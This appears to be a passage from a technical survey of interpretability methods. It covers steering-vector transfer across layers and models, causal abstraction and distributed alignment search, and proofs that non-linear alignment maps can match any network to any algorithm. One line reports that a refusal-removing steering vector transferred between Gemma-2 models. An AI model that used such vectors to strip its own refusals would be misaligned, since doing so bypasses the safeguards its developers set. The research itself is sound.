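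*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports even more similar directions. Three vectors from Gemma-3 12B, each found with a different type of cue in the prompt, had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other, despite coming from layers between 12 and 41. A fourth vector wasn't aligned with them. Vectors in Qwen-3.5 9B had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering with them had no effect on behaviour, so similarity between layers doesn't show that a direction affects what the model does.

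### Most of a linear fit between layers is copying

*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) scored how well the best linear map predicts each layer's activations from the previous layer's, and found a nearly perfect fit. This seems to suggest that directions would be easy to track as they turn from layer to layer, but the score fell markedly when the paper subtracted the earlier activation and tried to predict only what the block had added.

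The residual stream explains the difference. If a block adds a random output that is at right angles to the activation and a tenth as long, the old activation still accounts for 99 per cent of the squared length of the new one, even though it predicts nothing about the block's output. *Deja Vu* (2023) found that in OPT models, the cosine between a block's input and its output was close to 0, but the cosine between the input and the updated activation was close to 1 because the input was much longer than the output. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) adds that the activation grows longer with depth, which makes it harder for later blocks to change its direction.

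The first block is an exception. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) fed random tokens to GPT-2 and found that the activations before the first block were nearly orthogonal to those at every later layer. The first block made the activations about 11 times longer, so what it added was much larger than what was already there.

Whole activations can barely change even when a concept's direction turns sharply. For example, suppose an activation has three numbers. The first varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 100, for reasons unrelated to the concept. The second is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and the third is zero. If a block moves the concept from the second number to the third, the concept's direction turns by 90 degrees, but copying the old activation still explains more than 99.9 per cent of the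 variation in the new one. A good overall fit doesn't show that the map works for a particular concept, so researchers have to check how well it carries over that concept's direction.

*Steering Awareness* (2025) mapped directions to a later layer in a narrow case, using models that report whether they have been steered. It used 140 concepts to fit an affine map (a matrix plus a constant offset) from the vector added to the model to the change this caused at layer 41. On other concepts, the predicted change had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the actual change, compared with 0.44 for a map that only rescaled the vector and 0.31 for one that always predicted the same shift. For "anger", however, the predicted change suppressed the concept and promoted words such as "Yes" and "detect". Much of what the map predicted was apparently the model's report of being steered.

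### Which angles belong to the model

These cosines would mean little if one could change them without changing the network's behaviour. Yao and colleagues showed that this is possible for queries and keys in ordinary dot-product attention. Most current models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Yao and colleagues prove that this restricts which coordinate changes preserve behaviour, but that angles can still change because each pair can be rescaled independently.

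The keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If we multiply the first two coordinates of every key by 3 and divide those of every query by 3, the dot products between queries and keys don't change, and neither does the model's output. But the cosine similarity between the two keys rises to 0.9. One method for saving memory uses the cosine similarity between stored keys to decide which to discard, so it could discard different tokens in two networks that behave identically.

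In the residual stream, normalisation rules out most of these changes. Each block divides the activation by its length before using it (some models also subtract the mean). Suppose we double the first coordinate of every activation and try to compensate in the block's weights. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (2, 0) and (0, 1), which normalise back to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the weights would have to stay the same. But (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), which normalises to (0.89, 0.45) instead of (0.71, 0.71), so the unchanged weights now give a different result. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) proves that a linear step after the normalisation can compensate only for rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, all of which preserve angles.

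Each block adds to the activation without transforming it first, so any such rotation would have to be the same at every layer. Cosines between directions from different layers are therefore well defined too. Yao and colleagues still object to moving a direction from one layer to another just because both layers have the same number of dimensions. A cosine of 0.8 between directions from two layers does not show that the later blocks use the direction as the earlier ones did.

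### What models with the same output must share

Two separately trained models don't share a residual stream, so comparing their representations requires a theorem or a fitted map. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) asked which linear properties two models must share if their next-token probabilities are identical in every context. In both models, as in the framework of Park and colleagues, these probabilities depend on the inner products between a context vector and the word vectors.

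Earlier work had answered the question for models of equal width that satisfy a diversity condition. Under this condition, the context vectors span the whole space, and so do the differences between word vectors. The context vectors of the two models then satisfy

λ(s) = M λ̃(s)

for every text s and one invertible matrix M, where λ̃ is the second model's context vector. Marconato and colleagues dropped both requirements. They proved that models with the same probabilities are always related by an invertible linear map on certain subspaces, which contain the parts of the context and word vectors that affect the inner products. These subspaces have the same dimension in both models even if one model is much wider. Outside them, the vectors can differ in any way, including non-linearly.

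The "all or none" theorem concerns what happens when a question q follows a text s. A model represents the question linearly if, in the part of the space that matters for the answer,

λ(s followed by q) = A λ(s) + a,

with the same matrix A and vector a for every text. If q is "Is the text written in English?", a linear probe on λ(s) then gives the log-odds of "yes" over "no" that the model would assign after the question. Substituting Mλ̃ for λ in the simple case gives

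λ̃(s followed by q) = M⁻¹AM λ̃(s) + M⁻¹a,

so the second model also represents the question linearly. In the general case, the relevant parts of the vectors must lie in the subspaces that affect the output. Either all models with the same probabilities then have the property or none do. The theorem doesn't establish that any of them has it.

Parallel displacements carry over less well. Suppose every context vector in a model has zero as its third number, and the displacements are (1, 0, 5) from "easy" to "easiest" and (1, 0, −3) from "lucky" to "luckiest". The third number never affects a probability, so a two-dimensional model in which both displacements are (1, 0) gives exactly the same output, even though the displacements in the first model have a cosine of −0.87. Marconato and colleagues prove only that the displacements stay parallel inside the subspace that affects the probabilities.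 Real models often show parallel displacements in plots of the whole space, so something beyond their output probabilities must keep the parts outside that subspace small. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm may be responsible.

The theorem applies only to models with the same vocabulary and exactly the same probabilities. Real models only approximate the distribution of text, and they differ in how they do so. Like the other proofs based on the softmax, the theorem covers only the final activation. M can also stretch some directions more than others, so equivalent models need not share any angles between directions.

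### Carrying vectors between models

Experiments can test middle layers directly. Researchers run two models on the same texts and fit a map from one set of activations to the other. If

h_B ≈ M h_A + b,

a steering vector v from model A becomes Mv in model B. The offset b cancels because v is a difference between two activations. A probe has to go through a map fitted in the opposite direction, from B to A, so that it can score B's activations. If that succeeds, the concept must have a linear readout in B, because the map followed by the probe is itself a weighted sum of B's activation.

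Most early experiments moved vectors within one family of models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that a probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model could be moved to the 160-million-parameter model without retraining, and its accuracy was similar to that of a probe trained there. Vectors that changed the language of a response also transferred from Gemma-2 2B to 9B, but sparse autoencoders needed further training. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a map between models using only their word vectors. With this map, steering vectors from the Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters had similar effects in the 8-billion-parameter model in most cases.

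Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, offer a reason why directions could transfer between models. They assume that models trained on the same data learn the same features, and that each model's activation space is a projection of one larger shared space. An affine map then connects two models' activations if the same features are active with the same strengths in both. They fitted such a map between Gemma-2 2B and 9B on ten million tokens. A vector that removed refusals in one model had about the same effect after transfer as the other model's own vector, both from 2B to 9B and from 9B to 2B. On most of the multiple-choice tasks they tested, steering with transferred vectors gave results that correlated closely with those from the model's own vectors.

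These results are harder to interpret because Bello and colleagues added the map's offset to each transferred vector, although it should have cancelled. Every vector therefore contained the same extra shift, regardless of the behaviour it corresponded to.

Their direct evidence for shared features is weaker still. They used a linear map to predict the smaller model's 16,384 autoencoder features from the larger model's, pairing them by their position in the list, and report an error of about 114. If each feature vector has length 1, as is usual in sparse autoencoders, the whole list has a norm of 128. The larger model's features have 3,584 dimensions, so a linear map from them can fit about 22 per cent of the variation in any list of that length, and would leave an error of about 113 even if the two lists were unrelated. The random matrices in their comparison left much larger errors, perhaps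 only because their entries were larger.

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether directions transfer between three models from different families, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted maps on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts and used them to move probes and mean differences for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair of models. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target probe's AUROC above the chance level of 0.5. For a target probe at 0.97, keeping 85 per cent means scoring 0.90. The transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the target's own steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 cases.

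The gap between probes and steering vectors is less certain than these figures suggest. Probe scores close to the maximum make losses look small, and on a scale that corrects for this, the probes did better in only 9 of 12 cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance. The maps explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variation in activations on new neutral texts but only 13 to 47 per cent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, which may account for part of the loss in steering. The probes still worked despite these errors, which is possible because a map can miss most of an activation and still preserve the score along one direction.

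Affine maps don't always transfer steering vectors successfully. Bello and colleagues mention a concurrent study with mixed or negative results, but that study fitted its maps on the same data it used to find the steering vectors.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

These results bear on the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that as neural networks grow, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. Yao and colleagues point out that its truth, like that of the linear representation hypothesis, depends on which differences between representations count as different descriptions of the same thing. If any linear map is allowed, a finite test can be trivial, because with, say, 1,000 texts and 4,096 dimensions, a linear map can usually match any two sets of activations perfectly. If only distance-preserving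 maps are allowed, models of different widths will almost never agree. Most published tests fall between these extremes and ignore only differences in rotation and overall scale.

Murphy and Brostow tested whether a rotation is enough to align the directions in different models. For each word in the vocabulary, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. They first compared the cosines between the directions for 1,456 words across 23 language models with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and shuffled words score 0.002, models from different families agreed at 0.50 in the first block and 0.78 in late layers. The word vectors alone scored 0.64, so the learned layers eventually made the models more alike.

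They then fitted a rotation between pairs of models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer vectors for 300 others. Steering a model towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburettor". To test for such side effects, they correlated the transferred vector's effects on about 2,500 other words with those of the target model's own vector. The table shows averages over 56 transfers between model families.

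| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation, adjusted for each model's covariance | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Best linear map using word vectors alone | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Rotations fitted to shuffled words did no better than chance. Adjusting for how much each model's vectors vary along different directions removed nearly all of the linear map's advantage (second row), so that advantage came almost entirely from rescaling.

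Neither the theorem of Marconato and colleagues nor normalisation explains why a rotation works so well. The theorem allows maps that stretch the space, and normalisation fixes the angles within one model but doesn't make them match the angles in another. Murphy and Brostow suggest that the models learn the same relations among concepts because they learn about the same world, but leave testing this explanation to future work.

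The vectors in this study come from single words in the models' output, so models that predict similar text will tend to have similar vectors. Even with random blocks in place of the trained ones, so that only the word vectors were trained, the similarity score was 0.57. The result is therefore weaker evidence about concepts such as honesty, which no single output word represents.

### Seeds, scale and architecture

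Two training runs that differ only in their random seed should come closest to meeting the theorem's conditions, since they share data, vocabulary and width. Murphy and Brostow summarise early comparisons of such runs, in which individual neurons rarely matched but groups of neurons spanned similar subspaces. The transfer experiments above give little evidence about the effect of the seed, because they compared published models that also differ in size or training data.

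Differences in scale seem to matter less once models are large enough. In Murphy and Brostow's comparison, agreement rose with size up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off. It still varied by model family, and Gemma-3 models scored only 0.66 to 0.71. Where steering vectors transferred successfully within a family, the models differed in size by at most about eightfold. Bello and colleagues leave open whether vectors from a 100-million-parameter model would work in one with 70 billion.

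Changing the type of network had a much larger effect. Murphy and Brostow rotated vectors from language models into image classifiers trained without text. The vectors raised the right class's score in all 437 pairs of models, but by only 23 per cent as much as the classifier's own vectors, and about two-thirds of the increase also went to related classes. They found no such alignment for vision models trained without labels, even though the ordinary activations of these models did resemble those of language models.

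### Whether evidence outlasts the model

Lee and colleagues object more generally that evidence about language models doesn't accumulate the way it does in physics, because developers keep replacing the models while the universe stays the same. A concept that is linear in one model may not be linear in a successor with different training data or a different architecture.

The "all or none" theorem gives only a limited answer because it covers only the last layer of models with identical probabilities, and developers build a successor to predict or behave differently. It also requires that someone has already found a linear property in one model.

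Transfer experiments are more useful. They show that truthfulness and sentiment were linearly readable in three models from different developers, and that researchers could find the directions using maps fitted on unrelated text. The next model of the same kind will probably be at least partly similar. But researchers can fit a map only after the new model exists, and they need labelled examples from it to check that the transferred probe works. They could use the same examples to train a new probe and test directly whether the concept is linear in that model.

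## How are networks matched to algorithms, and where is linearity assumed?

Probes and steering vectors usually test one concept at a time. To explain how a network solves a task, researchers also need to know which intermediate quantities it computes and how it combines them. A common approach is to write a simple algorithm for the task and then search the network's activations for the algorithm's variables, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". Under causal abstraction, the theory behind this search, an algorithm describes a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network. This definition doesn't require linear representations. Researchers introduce linearity when they decide which changes to the network could correspond to changing a variable.

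### An algorithm as a causal graph

The standard example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, but (A, B, C, C) is False. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

E₁ is True if the first two items are equal, and E₂ is True if the last two items are equal. The answer is True if E₁ and E₂ have the same value.

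In a causal graph, each variable is a node with its own rule, and arrows point to it from the variables its rule uses. An intervention replaces one rule with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. If we set E₁ to False for the input (A, A, B, B), the answer becomes False, even though the first two items are still equal.

Other algorithms give the same answers. One could compute only E₁ and work out the rest in a single step, and another could copy the first item and leave all the work until the end. The three agree on every input, so researchers can't tell from a network's answers which one it uses. To find out, they have to intervene on the network.

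### One swap by hand

An interchange intervention runs the computation on one input, the base, but replaces part of it with the same part computed from another input, the source. Suppose each item is 0 or 1, the base is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source is (0, 1, 1, 1). E₁ is True and E₂ is False on the base, and the reverse holds on the source, so the answer is False for both. If we copy E₁ from the source into the base, both variables are False and the answer becomes True. Without the intervention, neither input gives that answer, so a network couldn't pass this test by copying the source's answer.

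In their essay on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues constructed a small network for this task by hand. Its first hidden layer has four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

Let p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄. With items of 0 or 1, p is 0 if the first pair match and 1 if they differ, and q does the same for the second pair. A second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and the output is

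y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

An output of zero means True and a positive output means False. y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 if exactly one pair differs, and zero otherwise.

The first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 1) for the base and (0, 1, 0, 0) for the source. Copying the first two neurons from the source gives (0, 1, 0, 1), so p and q are both 1 and y = ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0. The network outputs True, as the algorithm predicts. Copying only h₁ would have wrongly left the output at False, because h₁ is zero on both inputs. Copying both neurons also works for every other swap of E₁, because the later layers use only p and q.

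### Constructive abstraction

This network and algorithm meet the definition of a constructive abstraction. Each variable in the algorithm gets its own set of neurons, and no neuron belongs to two sets. A rule τ translates the activations of each set into a value of its variable. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if

τ(network after an intervention) = algorithm after the translated intervention

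for every input and every intervention that τ can translate. Here E₁ gets h₁ and h₂, and τ makes it True if they are equal. The second hidden layer has no variable, so the match ignores it.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, prove that every such match combines three operations: dropping neurons, merging the remaining neurons into sets, and merging values. In the example, the last operation turns (1, 0) and (0, 1) into the single value "different". They also built a larger network by hand for items with three possible shapes. It has 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of base and source for each variable, and 531,441 combinations if E₁ and E₂ take their values from separate sources. A computer check confirmed that the network and the algorithm agree on all these combinations.

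These tests insert only activations that the network computes from real inputs, so each activation stands for the value that the algorithm's variable takes on the same input. If two inputs produce the same activation but different values of the variable, the match fails.

### Variables spread over several neurons

A trained network may not keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a two-neuron network that should answer True only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input by 20 degrees,

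h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers True if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying x₁ from the source changes the algorithm's answer to True. The network's activations are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Copying h₁ gives a total of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers False, and the match fails. If we first undo the rotation, the activations become (0, 1) and (1, 1) again. Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), which we rotate forward to (0.60, 1.28). The total is now 1.88, so the network answers True.

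The first attempt failed only because of the choice of coordinates. Researchers therefore allow an alignment map φ, an invertible function that expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. An algorithm is a distributed abstraction of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network in these new coordinates. The map must be invertible so that researchers can edit the coordinates and then convert them back into an activation that the next layer can use.

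### Distributed alignment search

In real networks nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one by gradient descent:

1. Choose a layer, a variable such as E₁, and the number k of coordinates that will hold it.
2. Run the network on the base and the source up to that layer, and apply φ to both activations.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source.
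4. Apply the inverse of φ and run the remaining layers on the result.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer after the same swap, and adjust φ to make that answer more likely.

The loss is

L(φ) = −Σ log p(y* | base, source, φ),

where y* is the algorithm's answer after the swap and the sum runs over the training examples. An example adds 0.11 to the loss if the network gives y* a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. Only φ changes during training, while the network's own weights stay fixed. To match several variables at once, researchers give each its own block of coordinates and its own source. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, a further block holds whatever is irrelevant to the algorithm.

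The measure of success is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (swaps after which the network answers y*) / (all swaps tested).

If the base and the source were always the same input, no swap would change anything, and IIA would equal the network's ordinary accuracy.

In the original method, researchers choose k by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS to study the language model Alpaca. This version also learns a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each rotated coordinate. The mask determines how many coordinates each variable gets, so researchers don't have to repeat the search for every possible size.

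Neither the loss nor IIA checks the translation τ for intermediate variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers using DAS fix τ only for the output and take a low loss as enough evidence that the rest of the match exists.

### What rotations found

Geiger and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer network on the equality task, with random vectors as the items. The table shows the best IIA from three searches in a network with 16 neurons per layer, using eight coordinates for each variable. Guessing would score 0.50. The last column shows the best result from a search that used groups of whole neurons instead of a rotation.

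| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Whole neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ and E₂ | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| E₁ only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first item | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

These results suggest that the network computes both equalities in its first layer and has combined them by the third, but that conclusion depends on the choice of map. When Sutter and colleagues allowed non-linear maps, the drop in later layers disappeared. The 0.90 for E₁ alone probably means the search failed to find the best rotation, since a rotation that works perfectly for both variables must also work for E₁. The accuracies may be inflated because they were measured on the swaps used to train the maps, but Sutter and colleagues saw a similar pattern with rotations on held-out swaps.

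A perfect IIA can also leave unclear what the network stores. Geiger and colleagues fitted a second rotation inside the coordinates for E₁ to test whether they held only the items' identities. The IIA for the first item's identity was 0.51, so the network seems to represent equality itself.

The same test gave a different result in BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed by one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and some contained "not", which reverses the answer. At layer 9, BERT perfectly matched an algorithm with variables for negation and for the relation between the two words. But the coordinates for the relation split almost perfectly into two parts that held the identities of the words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT could have been storing both words there without having computed their relation.

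They also ran DAS on untrained networks that scored 50 per cent on the equality task. The search could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took this as reassurance that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure. The result for large networks is less reassuring, because the search evidently found usable structure in them.

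### Each class of map assumes a code

Sutter and colleagues compare three classes of alignment map, each corresponding to a hypothesis about how networks encode information. The simplest is the identity map, φ(h) = h. With this map, researchers can only choose which neurons to assign to each variable, so they can find a match only if the network encodes different variables in different neurons.

The second class is φ(h) = Rh, where R is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the activation. If P contains the first k rows of R, a swap turns the base activation h_b and the source activation h_s into

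h′ = h_b + PᵀP(h_s − h_b).

The matrix PᵀP projects onto a k-dimensional linear subspace. The swap changes only the part of the activation inside that subspace, so it can succeed only if the subspace contains the variable. DAS relies on this form of the linear representation hypothesis.

Orthogonal matrices in fact assume slightly more. With k = 1 and a direction u of length 1, the formula becomes

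h′ = h_b + (uᵀh_s − uᵀh_b)u,

so the same vector u reads the value from the source and writes it into the base. In the earlier example of two features at 53 degrees, reading feature 1 took the vector (1, −0.75) and changing it took (1, 0). No rotation can swap that feature exactly without disturbing the other, although a general invertible matrix can. Rotations suit variables whose subspaces are at right angles, which superposition doesn't guarantee.

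The third class consists of reversible neural networks, which can untangle non-linear codes. A typical layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = a + F(b), b′ = b + G(a′),

where F and G can be any functions, including small neural networks. We can always undo the layer by computing b = b′ − G(a′) and then a = a′ − F(b).

The onion representations that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks show what this adds. In the one-dimensional example, the sequences AA, AB, BA and BB had the values 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. Let b be this value and a be an unused coordinate that is always zero. If F returns +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, and G(a′) = −a′, then a′ is ±1 and encodes the first token, and b′ is ±0.1 and encodes the second. To copy the second token of BB into AA, we change (a′, b′) for AA from (1, 0.1) to (1, −0.1). Undoing the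 layer then gives a = 0 and b = 0.9, which is AB.

No rotation can do this, because a rotation always moves the base by an amount proportional to its difference from the source. The swap should lower the value by 0.2 whether the source is AB or BB, but 0.2 is the whole difference between AA and AB and only an eleventh of the difference between AA and BB.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues cite onion representations as a reason to keep linearity out of the definition of causal abstraction. In their view, rotations are enough if the linear representation hypothesis is correct, and researchers should be free to use other invertible maps if it isn't. According to its original description, DAS could also use non-linear maps in principle, but they would be harder to implement efficiently.

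A low IIA with rotations therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the variable.

### Are neurons better units than they seemed?

Identity maps went out of favour because single neurons appeared to respond to unrelated things. Several studies in 2026 challenged that view, using "neurons" to mean the hidden units inside a transformer's feed-forward blocks. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with these neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

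Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. They suggested that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Cammarata argues that many apparently mixed neurons developed during training by extending what they detected, like one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". The percentages depend on what counts as one job and whether weak activations are included, as Cammarata acknowledges.

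A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how many neurons matter at a time. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in those experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models and found that results vary with size. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but their number grew about twentyfold, so a smaller share can still be far too many neurons to assign to variables by hand.

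Anthropic published two studies of neurons on 23 November 2026. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to the output, not only what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and one about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. However, making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

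These findings make identity maps more plausible inside feed-forward blocks. But even when neurons have clear functions, an identity map requires researchers to find all the neurons that carry a variable, and none of those neurons can also carry another variable. If an algorithm had one variable for authors' names and another for programs' names, the "John" neuron would contribute to both, but an identity map could assign it to only one.

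The findings also don't apply to the coordinates of the residual stream, where researchers often use DAS. In a feed-forward block, the non-linearity acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the hidden units would change what the block computes. But changes to the weights can cancel a rotation of the residual stream, so there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful.

The trained equality network is a small but not conclusive counterexample to the neuron assumption. The learned rotation scored 1.00, while the best match to whole neurons found in the search scored 0.60. Choosing the neurons closest to the rotation raised the whole-neuron score to 0.73 for Geiger and colleagues. The search tried only groups of neighbouring neurons, although the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Sutter and colleagues added neurons to each group one at a time, regardless of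 position, and identity maps still generally did worst of the three classes of map.

### Why intervention was expected to improve on probes

Interventions can detect when a network never uses information that a probe can read. Suppose we add a neuron to the hand-built network that is 1 when E₁ is True and 0 otherwise, but don't connect it to the next layer. A probe could read E₁ from this neuron with 100 per cent accuracy. Swapping the neuron's value would never change the network's answer for the base. But the algorithm's answer changes whenever E₁ differs between the base and the source, which happens half the time if the items are random. The neuron's IIA would therefore be 50 per cent.

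Another problem with flexible probes is that they can compute a concept that the network has not computed. For example, a non-linear probe could find E₁ from the raw items alone. Researchers proposed remedies, such as testing whether a probe could memorise random labels or penalising its complexity, but never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. Interventions seemed to avoid this question because the network's own later layers have to respond correctly to the edited activation.

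But DAS trains the alignment map on the algorithm's answers, so the map could also be computing part of the answer itself. Sutter and colleagues argue that the old dispute about probes therefore applies to these maps too. They prove that, under certain conditions, for any network and any algorithm, there is an invertible map that matches the two. Work from November 2026 shows that even linear maps can produce false matches.

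## Why can any network be matched to any algorithm without linearity?

In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that if alignment maps can be non-linear, almost any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same answers, even if the network computes nothing like the algorithm's variables. They also trained non-linear maps on real networks, and some of these matched an algorithm to a network that had not learned the task at all.

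### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give a simple version of the test for an algorithm with one variable. The two must give the same answer after a swap of that variable, for every choice of base and source. According to the 2025 theorem, some alignment map passes this test whenever five assumptions hold:

1. The inputs are countable, which means that one could list them as a first, a second, a third and so on. Texts and digital images meet this condition, but arbitrary real numbers don't.
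2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activation.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some activation at that layer makes the rest of the network prefer it outright, without a tie.
4. The network has enough room. Each of the algorithm's variables gets a coordinate of its own, a variable computed from another one sits in a later layer, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
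5. The network solves the task.

Only the fourth assumption involves the algorithm's inner steps, and it concerns just their number and order. A layer with 16 neurons has room for any 15 variables.

The theorem covers only swaps that insert values computed from real inputs, including inputs on which researchers have already made other swaps. Distributed alignment search tests the same kind of swap. A match could still fail if researchers set a coordinate to an arbitrary number.

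### A match built from four inputs

The hierarchical equality task gives a small example of how the proof works. The algorithm's only variable is E₁, whether the first two items are equal. The algorithm computes E₂, whether the last two items are equal, in its final step.

Suppose the network has a layer with two neurons. The later layers ignore the second neuron and answer True if the first is positive and False if it is negative. The table shows four inputs, their activations and, in the last column, the new coordinates that the alignment map will assign to each activation.

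| Input | Items | E₁ | E₂ | Answer | Activation | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | True | True | True | (1, 0.1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | True | False | False | (−1, 0.2) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | False | True | False | (−1, 0.3) | (3, 3) |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | False | False | True | (1, 0.4) | (4, 4) |

By this layer, the network has already computed its answer and stored it in the first neuron. A probe could still read E₁ from the second neuron, but nothing later in the network uses that value. A sound method should therefore find that E₁ plays no causal role at this layer.

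No linear map can match E₁ to this layer. With any linear map, a swap changes the base by a fixed matrix times the difference between source and base. Inputs 1 and 4 differ by (0, 0.3), and inputs 2 and 3 differ by (0, 0.1). Putting input 4's value of E₁ into input 1 must therefore change the first neuron three times as much as putting input 3's value into input 2, and in the same direction. But the first swap has to lower the neuron to turn True into False, and the second has to raise it to turn False into True.

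A non-linear map has no such difficulty. Let the first new coordinate stand for E₁ and let the second be the spare one. Each coordinate contains the number of the input, so each identifies the whole input. Swapping the first coordinate from source 3 into base 1 turns (1, 1) into (3, 1), which none of the four inputs produces on its own. There are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of source and base, and the algorithm requires these answers:

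| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1 | True (natural) | True | False | False |
| Base 2 | False | False (natural) | True | True |
| Base 3 | True | True | False (natural) | False |
| Base 4 | False | False | True | True (natural) |

The four natural combinations use the same input as base and source. Their activations are fixed, and the network already gives the right answers for them because it solves the task. For the other 12 combinations, we can choose which activation the inverse map returns. We send the six that require True to the unused activations (5, 1) through (5, 6), and the six that require False to (−5, 1) through (−5, 6).

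The complete map swaps these 16 activations with the 16 pairs of new coordinates and leaves every other point in the plane unchanged, so it is invertible. To test base 1 with source 3, we apply the map, replace the first coordinate with the source's to get (3, 1), and apply the inverse, which gives an activation whose first number is −5. The network then answers False, which matches the algorithm. The other 15 cases also match, so the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100 per cent.

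The coordinates also translate correctly into variables, since a first coordinate of 1 or 2 means E₁ is True and 3 or 4 means it is False. So the example meets the full definition of a match, not just the accuracy test. But all the reasoning happens inside the map, whose inverse contains a table that combines the source's E₁ with the base's E₂. The network only turns the sign of a number into an answer.

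The construction doesn't depend on E₁. We could fill the 12 free cells of the table in 2¹² = 4,096 ways, and a suitable map would exist for each. Each way corresponds to some algorithm that gives the right answers on the four inputs, because the variable could be the identity of the input.

### From four inputs to all of them

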